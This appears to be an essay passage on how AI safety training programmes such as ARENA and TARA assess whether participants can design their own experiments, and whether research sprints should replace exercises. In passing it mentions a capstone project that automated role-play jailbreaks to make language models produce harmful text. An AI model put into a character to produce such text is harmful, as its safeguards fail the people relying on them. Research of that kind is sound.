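Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* leave more decisions to the solver. In most months, this interpretability research group releases a small trained network and challenges people to work out what algorithm it has learned. One network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. Solvers get the trained weights and a starter notebook but have to choose their own experiments, and Bau Lab doesn't mention any automatic test.

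A marker could still check an answer by asking for predictions. If the student thinks the second network attends to the largest number and copies it, they should predict that blocking attention to the 8 in the list 3, 8, 5 will make it answer 5. A computer could score a dozen such predictions without telling the student which experiments to run. The score would show whether the student had found the right explanation, but the marker would also need a record of what they ran to see whether they had chosen their experiments well or tried everything.

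Projects don't settle the question either. ARENA ends with a capstone week on a topic participants choose, and the eighth round added a hackathon. ARENA described the capstones in its fourth round as a chance to try real safety research. O'Rourke and McDougall went further and treated a successful capstone as evidence that participants understood the material well enough to work with it unsupervised. They single out one project on how a network trained to solve mazes comes to pursue the wrong goal, and another that automated a way of getting language models to produce harmful text by having them play a character.

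A project like that requires people to choose prompts, metrics and controls, so it is better evidence that they can choose experiments than any number of passed tests. It is much less clear how well it measures that ability. O'Rourke and McDougall described a sample of projects that had particularly impressed them, which shows what the best participants could do but not what the typical one could. Those projects often had experienced mentors, who may have made some of the important choices. Many participants also arrive with research skills. In the eighth round, 12 of the 26 held or were studying for doctorates, and eight had already worked on AI safety.

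O'Rourke and McDougall proposed judging future projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and replicability, and engineering practice. The ARENA reports from the sixth round to the eighth give no scores on these criteria. ARENA could check whether such scores are consistent by having two people mark each project independently and comparing the marks. Adding the choice of experiments as a separate criterion would also help, because a clear, original and well-engineered project can still lack the control that would have shown its conclusion was wrong.

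TARA reports that three participants got part-time roles in AI safety directly because of experience from their three-week projects. This is encouraging but weak evidence that outsiders find projects informative, since only 19 people completed the course and there was no comparison group.

### Exercises or research sprints

If projects exercise the more important abilities, a programme could spend more time on projects. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the knowledge in the notebooks isn't what holds back new safety researchers. It would replace the taught weeks with four one-week research projects, after an optional week on research tools and working habits. Applicants would learn the notebook material beforehand.

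A past participant who replied to the proposal agrees. They enjoyed ARENA and rate the material highly, but say that practice on specific problems hasn't transferred much to their own research. They think the hard parts of research are taste, asking the right questions and designing good experiments, while ARENA mainly teaches technical skill, which coding agents can increasingly supply. This is one person's experience, but they went on to do research, and their view fits the patching example. If an agent writes that function, choosing the prompt is a larger share of the researcher's remaining work.

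The best argument for keeping the exercises is that many people wouldn't do them alone. JamesH, who works at ARENA, expects sprints would be more effective for people who already knew the material, but doubts that enough such people would apply. TARA's results support this doubt, since participants gave themselves an average 42% chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone. Another commenter calculates that someone spending one day a fortnight on a notebook would need most of a year to qualify.

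Sprints might also give participants less choice than intended. One commenter expects people to arrive out of practice, and says the organisers would therefore have to supply very specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. More specific projects leave participants fewer decisions to make. If the organisers set the prompt, metric and control, a week-long project becomes a long exercise without a test.

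Neither side has measured how well participants choose experiments. JamesH mentions an unpublished analysis in which attending ARENA seemed to make a difference for applicants on the borderline of admission, but concedes that having ARENA on their CVs could explain it. Participants in ARBOx, the two-week version, rated their agreement that it had helped them develop technical skills at an average of 9.15 out of 10. The organiser who gives this figure adds that end-of-programme ratings can mislead and that a six-month follow-up is under way. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to a week of notebooks or a week-long sprint, give both groups the same unfamiliar model and question, and have markers who didn't know the group assignments judge the experiments each person chose.

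Until somebody does that, I think there is a stronger case for keeping the exercises and adding projects than for replacing the exercises. A student who can't write or check a patching function will struggle to judge whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a bug. Several participants in recent rounds also asked for more project time, which ARENA could provide by trimming the notebooks that few people finish.

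The notebooks could also leave more of the experiment's design to students. The person who wrote much of ARENA's material advises exercise writers to end each section with a satisfying result, ideally a plot or some output from a language model, instead of just a passed test. A plot gives students something to interpret, but if the notebook has already specified the prompts and the metric, they are interpreting an experiment somebody else designed. A patching notebook could keep the unit tests for the function but leave the comparison prompt blank. Before running the experiment, students would write down which prompt they had chosen and what result would change their mind.
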